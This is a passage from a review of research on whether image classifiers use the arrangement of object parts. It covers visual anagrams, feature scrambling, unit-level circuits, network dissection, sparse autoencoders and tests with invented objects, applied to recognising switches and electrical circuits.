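Jarvers and Neumann point out that silhouettes, like line drawings, are unlike the networks' training data. A network might use both local shape and global shape (the arrangement of parts) in photographs, but only local shape in silhouettes. In their own experiment, they compared networks' internal activations for photographs with those for silhouettes whose local or global shape they had degraded. CNNs that only pass activations from one layer to the next showed no sensitivity to global shape. Networks with feedback connections, or with shortcuts that skip layers (as ResNets have), showed weak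 sensitivity in the middle layers, but it disappeared towards the output. Those middle layers therefore contained some information about arrangement that the networks did not use in their answers.

### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Cutting up a picture damages the parts as well as their arrangement, and it creates false edges. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided both problems by scrambling features inside the network. They trained CNNs whose last convolutional units could each depend only on a small square of the picture, between 11 and 95 pixels wide, and one whose units could depend on the whole 224-pixel picture. They then froze each network, removed its final layer and trained a second CNN to classify pictures from the first one's activations.

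The second CNN could combine information from the whole picture. One version received the activations in their original positions. For another, the team shuffled the positions, using the same random order throughout training. The activations at each position moved together, which preserved the description of each part and changed only its location.

The team ran this experiment on 75,471 hand-drawn sketches, 37,322 animal photographs and ImageNet. When the activations kept their original positions, the second CNN improved accuracy on sketches considerably if the first had covered only small squares, and improved it slightly on the two sets of photographs. When the activations were scrambled, the gain on sketches was smaller and the gain on photographs vanished. A second CNN that couldn't combine neighbouring positions also gained very little, so the improvement did not come from having more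 layers. If anything, the experiment understates the value of arrangement, because the scrambled order never changed and the second CNN could have learned a few of the scrambled relations.

CNNs can therefore learn to use spatial relations when the task calls for it, which contradicts the strongest reading of the earlier work. How much they use them varies by class. Farahat and colleagues took networks trained without scrambling and scrambled their activations only during testing. When the first CNN covered 11-pixel squares, some ImageNet classes kept 91% of their score and others as little as 5%. Scrambling hardly affected rapeseed, brain coral and zebra. The most sensitive classes included water tower, horse cart and electric locomotive, which have no very distinctive texture. A light switch seems more likely to be among the sensitive classes, though nobody has reported its result.

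The networks used these relations only over limited distances. Once the first CNN covered squares 47 pixels wide, about 4% of the picture, larger squares brought little improvement, even for sketches. Farahat and colleagues found no sign that the networks combined features into the shape of a whole object. They suggest that medium-sized features are the most useful. A horse's head is common among horses and rare elsewhere, whereas a whole outline varies too much from one horse to another and a short curve occurs in too many other things.

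### Two animals from one set of pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests models on object anagrams, textured pictures in which the arrangement of the parts is nearly the only clue. Each anagram has 16 square pieces that show one animal in one order and a different animal in another. In the paper's example, the pieces of a wolf can be rearranged to make an elephant.

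The pictures come from a diffusion model, a program that starts with random noise and removes it gradually, guided by a description in words. At every step it estimates which part of the current picture is noise. To make a wolf that is also an elephant, the procedure has to satisfy two descriptions at once:

1. Start with one canvas of noise and choose a random rearrangement, *π*, of its 16 squares.
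2. Estimate the noise in the canvas as it stands, using the description of a wolf. Call this estimate *ε*₁.
3. Rearrange the canvas according to *π* and estimate the noise again, using the description of an elephant. Call this *ε*₂.
4. Move the squares of *ε*₂ back to their original places and add the two estimates: *ε* = *ε*₁ + *π*⁻¹(*ε*₂).
5. Remove some of this combined noise and repeat from step 2.

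Each correction makes the canvas look more like a wolf when the pieces are in one order and more like an elephant when they are in the other. A second round of the same process enlarges the picture to 256 × 256 pixels, so each piece is 64 pixels wide. The descriptions all specify a painting in the same black paint on a grey background, which keeps the texture uniform.

There are nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Doshi and colleagues made one anagram for every ordered pair of different animals, or 9 × 8 = 72 anagrams and 144 pictures. A model's Configural Shape Score is the share of anagrams for which it names *both* animals correctly:

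Configural Shape Score = anagrams with both pictures correct / all anagrams

Guessing rarely succeeds when a model must name both pictures correctly. A model that picks one of nine animals at random gets both right 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81), or less than one anagram in 72. A model that ignores the order of the pieces does even worse. Both pictures contain the same 16 pieces, so it gives the same answer for both. If it answers "wolf" for a wolf and an elephant, it gets only the wolf right. Such a model could name half of all the pictures correctly and still score zero.

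In practice the pieces are not quite identical. Before testing, the team cropped each picture to its central 224 × 224 pixels, which trims the pieces along the edge, and each order puts different pieces there. The seams between pieces also differ. A model could use these small differences without representing the animal's overall form. BagNets can test this because they use only small patches but can still detect whatever is at a seam. They named both animals in between one and four of the 72 anagrams, so features up to 33 pixels wide help very little in telling the animals apart.

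### Scores of 86 models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, whose scores ranged from near zero to almost the human level. The human participants saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose from nine icons. The table shows four of the models. In their names, "B" stands for a medium-sized transformer, and the number after it is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Anagrams solved, of 72 |
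|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Pictures with class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pictures with class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |

The two ViT-B/16 models are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but on this measure the one trained on class labels scores 23.61% and SigLIP scores 77.78%.

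A basic ResNet-50 solved only 12 anagrams (16.67%), but random guessing would solve about one, and a model that ignored order would solve none. BagNet-33 solved four, which suggests that seams and trimmed edges account for some of ResNet-50's 12, though probably not all. So the earlier conclusion that such networks have no sensitivity to arrangement was too strong.

Training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raise shape bias, but they hardly improved CNNs' scores on anagrams. Across all 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

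The Configural Shape Score also predicted performance on other tests better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with relying on the object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. This is some evidence that the anagrams measure more than skill at solving anagrams, although models with more or better training may do well on all these tests.

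### Where the pieces come together

To find out how a transformer solves an anagram, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide and therefore much smaller than the anagram's pieces. In one condition, each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it, and in the other, only from patches further away. The team applied the restriction to one layer at a time and never to the class token, a separate set of activations that collects information from all the patches for the final answer.

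Limiting the middle layers to nearby patches sharply lowered the score and changed the class token. The same limit did much less harm in early or late layers. Blocking nearby patches instead made almost no difference in any layer. The ViT-B/16 with the low score depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues infer that early layers process each patch with its surroundings, middle layers revise the representation of each patch using distant ones, and late layers collect the results.

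The comparison between near and distant patches is hard to interpret because the two restrictions block very different numbers of patches. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Restricting a patch to its neighbourhood therefore removes about 95% of its sources of information, while blocking the neighbourhood removes about 5%. Leaving each patch 13 randomly chosen partners would help to show whether distance or number matters. The cutoff for "distant" is also short, at two patches, or 28 pixels, compared with 64 pixels for an anagram piece. The finding about middle layers is more reliable, because every layer had the same restriction. The middle layers were again the most important when the team blocked distant patches in many layers at once, in four sizes of DINOv2.

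Doshi and colleagues also ran a second analysis, which works for CNNs as well. They compared a model's activations for the wolf and elephant of one anagram, which share the same pieces, with its activations for two wolves made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring model trained on captioned pictures, the wolf and elephant were more similar. This began to change past the midpoint, and by the last layers the two wolves were more similar and sharing pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, the pictures with shared pieces were still more similar in the last layers.

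### Why some models score higher

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to the models' training tasks. In training DINOv2, one network sees a small crop of a picture and has to match the output of another that sees a larger crop, which rewards relating a part to the whole. A caption likewise describes more than one part of a picture. The explanation is plausible, but comparing SigLIP with the ordinary ViT-B/16 can't confirm it, because the two also learned from very different data. The ordinary ViT learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. Models trained on captions typically learn from far larger collections gathered from the web, and one of the CLIP models in the study used LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned pictures. Such collections contain many paintings of animals, which may help because every anagram is a painting of an animal.

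The team's own results also suggest that architecture plays a role. A transformer has to record where each patch belongs, and the ordinary ViT-B/16 does this by learning a separate code for each position. Variants that encode the *relative* positions of patches, also trained on class labels, scored between 38.89% and 52.77%. If their training was otherwise comparable, changing the position encoding can close about half of the gap to SigLIP.

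It is also uncertain how much of an animal a model has to put together to recognise it. A wolf's head in an anagram may spread over two or four pieces. A model that recognises heads of that size could name the wolf without representing how its head, body and legs are arranged, much as Farahat and colleagues' CNNs used medium-sized features. BagNets rule out features up to 33 pixels wide as the explanation, but a head could easily be 100 pixels wide.

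All nine categories are familiar animals, and all the pictures come from one diffusion model, which can produce only some of the possible arrangements. Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 anagrams, 20 times as many, and the models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99. The small number of anagrams was therefore not a problem, but a larger set of similar pictures doesn't show that the results extend to photographs or manufactured objects. The strange paint texture probably doesn't explain the weaker models' failures, since they often recognise one of the two animals.

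### What an electrical circuit would require

A model that does not use the arrangement of parts would classify a cell, a bulb and two wires the same way whether or not they formed a loop, so it could not recognise an electrical circuit.

Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts is not enough to represent a circuit, because a circuit has no typical arrangement in the way that a wolf does. The circuit's parts can move a long way without changing the connections, but a tiny gap breaks the loop. Moving both wires to the same contact of the bulb also changes the picture only slightly, but the current then bypasses the bulb.

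Anagrams don't test whether a model can ignore a large change in layout or respond to a tiny gap. A random rearrangement leaves, on average, only one of the 16 pieces where it was, so the two pictures differ almost everywhere. A model could solve all 72 anagrams by learning what each animal usually looks like.

Whether a change to a circuit matters can depend on what its parts do. Reversing the cell makes no difference to an ordinary bulb, but a light-emitting diode would go out because it conducts in only one direction. Pictures of the two circuits could have almost the same layout apart from the type of lamp.

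A better test could use Doshi and colleagues' scoring rule. An experimenter could photograph many layouts twice, once with the loop closed and once with a small gap, and count a layout only if the model judged both photographs correctly. Random guessing would score 1/4, and a model that couldn't detect the gap would score zero. If the layouts were unlike any in training, a high score would be good evidence that the model follows connections. The model might still be following any unbroken line, whether or not it conducts, so a few of the closed loops should have a piece of string in place of a wire.

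## Part detectors and how they combine inside a network

In tests with anagrams and shuffled tiles, experimenters change the picture and record the network's answer. Other researchers look inside the network, at what each unit responds to and how the units of one layer feed those of the next. A CNN might contain a unit for levers, a unit for wall plates, and a later unit that is active only where a lever sits in the middle of a plate. Finding those units would be direct evidence that the network represents the arrangement of a switch's parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found something similar for cars in *Zoom In*.

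In a CNN, "unit" usually means one filter, whose activations form a coarse map of where it found a match.

### Finding out what a unit detects

The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. As with the examples for a probe, these photographs don't show for certain which concept the unit detects. The method also leaves out whatever activates the unit only moderately.

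A program can instead generate a picture by adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Olah and colleagues value this method because everything in the finished picture is there to make the unit more active. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the picture varies greatly with the starting image, the exact objective and the random seed. People must then interpret the picture, and they tend to find the concepts they expect.

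Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the interpreter with a score. They put together Broden, a collection of images with labels for 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels. For each unit, the team found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image, marked the region *M* above that level, and compared it with the region *L* that carries a given label:

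IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the pixel counts are summed over the images. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 200, and 60 are in both. The IoU is 60 / (100 + 200 − 60), or 0.25. Bau and colleagues gave each unit its highest-scoring label and counted the unit as a detector if the score was above 0.04.

None of these methods tests whether the network uses the unit. To test that, researchers set the unit's output to zero and measure how much accuracy falls for each class.

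Olah and colleagues' strongest evidence is for curve detectors, units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation. Besides collecting photographs and synthesising pictures, they drew artificial curves and rotated photographs, and found that as one detector stopped responding, the next in the family started. They also worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then set all the weights by hand and got units that behaved much like the originals. Few claims about units for whole objects have this much evidence.

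### A car detector built from wheels and windows

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. The connection between two of its convolutional units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. If a weight is positive, activity in the earlier unit at that position raises the later unit's activation, and if it is negative, that activity lowers it. So the weights show which parts matter and where each part has to be.

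One unit in a layer called mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network, detects cars. It combines features from the previous layers that respond to wheels and windows. Wheels raise its activation when they appear at the bottom of the area the filter covers, and windows raise it when they appear at the top.

A toy version shows what this accomplishes. Let the filter cover four positions, two above and two below. An earlier unit has an activation of 1 wherever there is a window and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for wheels. Windows get a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels get the reverse, and the car unit subtracts 2 from the total and turns negative results into zero. (All these numbers are invented, including the negative weights.)

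In an ordinary car, the two windows at the top contribute 2 and the two wheels at the bottom contribute 2, so the activation is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If the wheels are on top, both contributions are −2, the total is −6, and the activation is 0. The table compares these weights with two alternatives.

| What the image shows | −1 in the wrong places | 0 in the wrong places | +1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
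| Windows above wheels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheels above windows | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheels below, no windows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows and wheels in all four positions | 0 | 2 | 6 |

If every weight is +1, the unit responds to the right parts in any arrangement, so it responds to an overturned car as it would to an upright one. Using positive weights only where each part should appear is enough to exclude the overturned car. Negative weights matter for excluding a jumble, such as a scrapyard, that happens to contain windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues describe negative weights of this kind in their curve detectors, which are inhibited by earlier detectors of the opposing orientation.

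A unit wired this way represents an arrangement of parts, which a BagNet could do only within one of its small patches. It is also the kind of medium-sized feature that Farahat and colleagues thought most useful to CNNs. But the arrangement is local, and the filter moves over the whole picture. If one overturned car lies on top of another, the upper car's windows are directly above the lower car's wheels, and the toy unit would have an activation of 2 where the cars meet.

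In later layers of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced two parallel sets of units for dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over three layers, and then both feed units that respond to a head facing either way. The team calls this "unioning over cases". It somewhat surprised them, since the network could have relied on a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some of the intermediate units respond to a head with a neck only if the head is on the correct side.

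The later units no longer distinguish left from right. This might partly explain why the networks in Baker and Elder's experiment recognised animals whose halves faced opposite ways, but those were different networks, and nobody appears to have traced the connection.

Olah and colleagues present these few network circuits, all from one model, as illustrative examples. They found curve detectors in several other CNNs but say their evidence that different networks form the same features is anecdotal.

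### Counting object and part units

Network dissection surveys detectors more broadly, though mostly in networks from the 2010s. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found that colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers of AlexNet, while more detectors of objects and parts appear in its last convolutional layer. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The team suggests this is because a scene contains many objects.

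They checked the labels against human judgement in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters had agreed with a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For those 194 units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions.

Some units might match a label only because Broden has so many labels. The team tested this by rotating the layer's activations, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all 256. The mixtures contain the same information, and the next layer could undo the rotation without any loss of accuracy. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so concepts match individual units much more often than arbitrary directions.

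In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues counted detectors in a VGG-16 trained to name 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 kinds of part, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, as we would expect if the network builds objects from parts.

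The aeroplane detector that Räz discussed is a unit in the last layer. Its IoU with aeroplanes was only 9.0%, but a threshold on its activation distinguished ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (guessing gives 50%). Räz's worry about shiny tubes is still reasonable, because a GoogLeNet unit in the 2017 study responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

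A single label can describe a unit poorly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for combinations of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, to describe units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with one label per unit and 0.099 with up to ten. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten labels reached 0.17 and included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but excluded football fields.

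Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units and their formulas. They judged that 88 of them, or 69%, had learned a meaningful combination:

- 50 units grouped things with related names, such as kinds of tower.
- 28 grouped things that look alike but have unrelated names. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a detector of vertical rails.
- 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that is not blue.

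The units for sports fields and vertical rails are the relevant ones for batteries and switches. A sports field is a functional category, defined by people playing sport there. A unit that represented this function should respond to football fields too, but the sports-field unit leaves them out, so it more likely responds to a certain look of marked, level ground. The vertical-rail unit responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, which share a look but no function. Both units are abstract in that they cover many kinds of thing, but what those things share seems to be visual.

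The formulas are approximate. Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best candidates at each step of the search, so the search could have missed better formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) compared a similar search with an exhaustive method on 50 units of another CNN, DenseNet, and found that more than 30% of the search's formulas were not the best available. The formulas also can't describe a spatial relation such as "above", so the closest possible formula for the car detector is "wheel OR window".

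### One unit, several unrelated things

The other 31% of the units that Mu and Andreas inspected responded to at least some unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a well-known example, a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures synthesised to activate this unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a subtle feature that cats and cars share.

Units that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and they make a network's circuits hard to interpret. If two connected units each respond to five features, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features.

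The car detector suggests how polysemantic units arise. In the layer after mixed4c, InceptionV1 spreads the car information over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

Suppose two units respond to a dog with activations (1, 0), to a cat with (0, 1) and to a car with (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to a car and to one kind of animal, but the three patterns differ, so a later layer can still tell them apart. When a dog and a cat appear together, however, their activations add up to (1, 1), which is the same pattern as a car but stronger. Superposition works as long as the features that share units rarely occur in the same place.

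### Separating the mixture with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions in a layer's activations and not single units, researchers need a way to find the directions. Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on the activations of a larger one. The autoencoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *x* from the list:

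*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*), *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on large activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each image, or each patch, with as few features as possible. In the example with two units, it could use three features, one each for dogs, cats and cars.

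In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on patch activations from CLIP and DINOv2. Neither model is an image classifier with a fixed list of classes, though both can serve as the basis for one. Some CLIP features responded to things that look very different from one another. One responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

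The crash feature is relevant here because a crash, like a switch, is not defined by how it looks. But the feature also responded to damaged metal in general, a visual property common to many photographs of crashes. The cartoons are harder to explain that way. Stevens and colleagues found no match for either feature in DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions. The nearest candidate for "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps.

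To test whether a model uses a feature, the researchers changed the feature's value, reconstructed the activations and ran the rest of the model on them. They also added back the part of the original activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that the edit was the only difference. They report that changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. Suppressing a feature for sand or grass removed that material from a model's labelling of a scene without changing the other labels.

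Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an ordinary classifier, a ConvNeXt trained to name types of aircraft. Several features in its final stage corresponded to recognisable aircraft structures. Sharma blurred the image patches that activated selected features, and separately suppressed the features themselves, to measure the effect on the class scores. The features were relevant to the classes but only partly interpretable. Some also responded to unrelated things, and the features could be located only coarsely in the image.

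*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features from DINOv2 remain useful on images unlike the training data, which is at least a step towards working on unfamiliar objects.

Two studies from 2026 give reasons to be careful with all such features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used attributes that people had already labelled. Since an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, they matched each attribute to a small set of features. They made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If the matched features represent stripes, at least one should activate when stripes appear.

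Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Klotz and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, which have random weights. Of the measures they tried, only their own reliably distinguished the two. A good score on the other measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a language model could explain the features. They divided images into a 4 × 4 grid and had another model describe every square. The language model used the descriptions and activations for five images to guess what a feature detects, then used this guess to predict the feature's activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

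Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well. The score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual interpretability measures, and most of those did not correlate strongly with one another. In a small survey, the language model's scores correlated with human participants' scores at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87 and the survey covered only two features, for branches and water.

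A low score might be due to the descriptions rather than the feature, because the model that wrote them was told to mention only texture, shapes and colours. It might have described a feature for switches as "white rectangles".

### Freiesleben's objection

Freiesleben thinks that neural networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use, but he rejects the idea that single units represent them. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when instances of the concept are present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions.

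On the first condition, he finds network dissection's numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples in the 2017 study reach an IoU of only about 30%, and the 4% threshold is unexplained. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, while up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane".

The IoU scores are low partly because a unit can mark only 0.5% of all positions. If a kind of object covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that is active only inside those objects scores at most 0.5 / 5, or 10%. A unit whose activity was unrelated to the objects would score about 0.5%. A score of 4% is therefore well above chance, and it does not mean that the unit is right 4% of the time. The aeroplane unit, for example, has an IoU of 9.0% but a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Still, a unit with that accuracy makes many mistakes, and the presence of 37 aeroplane units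 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single unit represents the concept.

On the second condition, Freiesleben cites experiments in which removing a unit barely changed overall accuracy and lowered accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) draws the opposite conclusion from such results, arguing that overall accuracy is the wrong measure because a unit can be crucial for one class and irrelevant to the rest.

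Bau and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence. They ranked the units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort". The top four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how accurately the network distinguishes ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Units removed, of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
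|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Across classes, removing a class's own 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

These figures show that the network's recognition of each class depends mostly on a few units. They don't quite meet Freiesleben's challenge, which was to find individual units that coactivate with a concept and whose removal destroys its role. The team chose twenty units rather than one, and selected them for their importance to ski resorts, not for detecting snow. A closer test would remove every snow unit and check whether the network then classifies snowy scenes as if they had no snow.

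Freiesleben also cites research showing that a network's performance can improve when training discourages its units from specialising in particular classes. This shows that networks can do without specialised units, as the rotation experiment also implies, but a network that has them may still use them.

Part of the dispute is only apparent. Freiesleben calls Olah and colleagues perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units represent concepts, but their essay defines a feature as a direction, meaning a combination of units, and describes a car feature that the network spreads over several units. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. Freiesleben's two conditions apply to directions as well as to single units, and Stevens and colleagues' experiments with bird markings and sand are attempts to meet the second.

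### Typical looks and lists of looks

Even a unit that meets both conditions may represent less than its name suggests. A car detector built from wheel and window detectors encodes what cars usually look like from the side, not that they carry people from place to place. A bicycle parked under a shop window might activate it, while a sledge or a hovercraft would not, though both are vehicles.

One reply is that this expects too much of a unit in the middle of a network. Later layers can combine the car detector with detectors for other vehicles, as InceptionV1 combines its detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The combined unit would respond to vehicles of many shapes, but it would still detect only a set of appearances, so a new kind of vehicle would activate it only by resembling one of them.

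The same difficulty would arise with a switch detector. A brief search found no published unit or autoencoder feature for electrical switches, sockets, batteries or circuit boards. This is weak evidence that none exists, because network dissection can find only concepts in its label collection, and it might label a switch unit as something else, as happened with the sports-field unit. Many of the counts also come from networks trained on scenes, and a light switch does little to distinguish a kitchen from a bedroom.

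To look for a switch detector, an experimenter could rank the units of an ImageNet classifier by their importance to the class "switch", separately for toggles, rockers and slide switches. If each kind depended on different units, the network would probably have learned separate appearances. If all three depended on the same unit, that unit might respond to something they share, such as the wall plate, or it might respond to any of the three appearances. A unit for "toggle or rocker" has the same structure as the one for "cat face or car front". People see only the first as a single concept because they know what switches do.

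## Experiments with unfamiliar artificial objects

A network trained on thousands of pictures of toggle and rocker switches can name either kind because it resembles those pictures. Invented objects rule out this explanation because they appear in no training picture. How a network responds to an altered version of one therefore depends on what it encodes about objects in general.

Experimenters who invent the objects can also change one property while keeping the others fixed, which is hard to do with photographs. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the apparent similarity between networks and human vision comes from tests without this control. Faces, for example, resemble one another in colour and texture as well as shape, so a network that uses colour can predict the responses of a brain that uses shape.

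An invented object is still partly familiar to a network, because edges and corners like its own will have appeared in many photographs. But the network can't have learned which whole objects belong together.

### Moving a part and changing a relation

In a figure made of a short bar standing on a long one, the short bar can slide five millimetres along the long bar and still stand on it. This is a coordinate change, which alters a part's position but keeps its relations to the other parts. Raising the short bar five millimetres is a relational change, because the bars no longer touch. Similarly, moving the parts of an electrical circuit without breaking the loop is a coordinate change, while breaking the loop is a relational change.

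In 1996, Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to identify a small set of invented figures and then showed them altered versions, called foils. People were much more likely to mistake a foil for the original if it kept the relations between the parts. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and includes its figures in a collection of tests for neural networks.

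One explanation for the human result is that relations between parts help identify an object, so learning to classify objects makes people sensitive to them. If so, CNNs should become sensitive to them too. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, using CNNs trained to classify large sets of objects, and found that the networks did not share people's sensitivity to relational changes. Biscione and colleagues report that two standard CNNs treated the relational and coordinate foils as equally similar to the original.

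People might have rejected the relational foils just because these looked more different overall, so Malhotra and colleagues precisely controlled how they deformed the objects. The number of relational changes best predicted people's responses, whereas the CNNs were equally sensitive to every kind of change.

The team then changed the training so that only the relations between parts indicated the right class. This did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that human sensitivity to relations doesn't come from learning to classify. They think people infer a physical object from the image and see a relational change as a change in that object. For example, a gap between two bars that used to touch means they can no longer be a single rigid object.

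A network can only represent relations between parts if it represents the parts. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues tested whether networks represent parts in 2021 by cutting a two-part figure either at the joint or through one of the parts. People see the figure cut at the joint as more similar to the original. VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, did not show this pattern.

### How MindSet: Vision scores a network

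MindSet: Vision, a collection by Biscione and colleagues, covers 30 findings from psychology and offers three ways to test a network on them. One is to have the network classify altered pictures of familiar things, such as dotted line drawings of ImageNet objects. This can't work for invented objects, because the network has no class for them. Another is to train a decoder, a probe that estimates a property of the picture, such as the length of a line, from the activations of a frozen network.

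For relational and coordinate changes, Biscione and colleagues recommend comparing activations directly. The experimenter shows the network the original figure and a foil, records one layer's activations for each (*a* and *b*), and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two activation patterns are the same apart from overall strength. Suppose a layer has only three units, with activations of (4, 3, 0) for the original, (3, 4, 0) for the coordinate foil and (4, 0, 3) for the relational foil. The similarity to the original is 0.96 for the coordinate foil and 0.64 for the relational foil. This layer would match the human pattern, in which the coordinate foil is more like the original because it keeps the relations.

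Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the 30 findings. The networks were CNNs and vision transformers with designs from about 2015 to 2022, and some had learned from captioned pictures. They did not show human sensitivity to relations between parts. They did better on two other tests that used simple figures:

- People notice a change from a straight edge to a curved one more readily than a change from a slight curve to a stronger one. A straight edge looks straight from almost any angle, whereas the apparent degree of a curve varies with the viewpoint. The networks showed the same preference.
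- People see a square partly hidden behind a circle as a whole square, not as a square with a notch cut out of it. The networks' activations followed this pattern too.

For each network, the main results come from the layer with the largest difference between conditions. This choice favours positive findings, and Biscione and colleagues warn that some of the human-like results disappear in a more detailed analysis. Its effect on the negative finding is less clear. If they looked for the largest difference in either direction, a small human-like preference in one layer could have gone unreported because another layer had a larger opposite preference.

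A model could solve the anagram images by learning what each familiar animal usually looks like. It would not need a general way to represent "touching" or "above", so it could still treat the two foils alike. This may explain why some models score highly on anagram images despite the result for relations, but it is only one possible explanation because the experiments used different models and measures.

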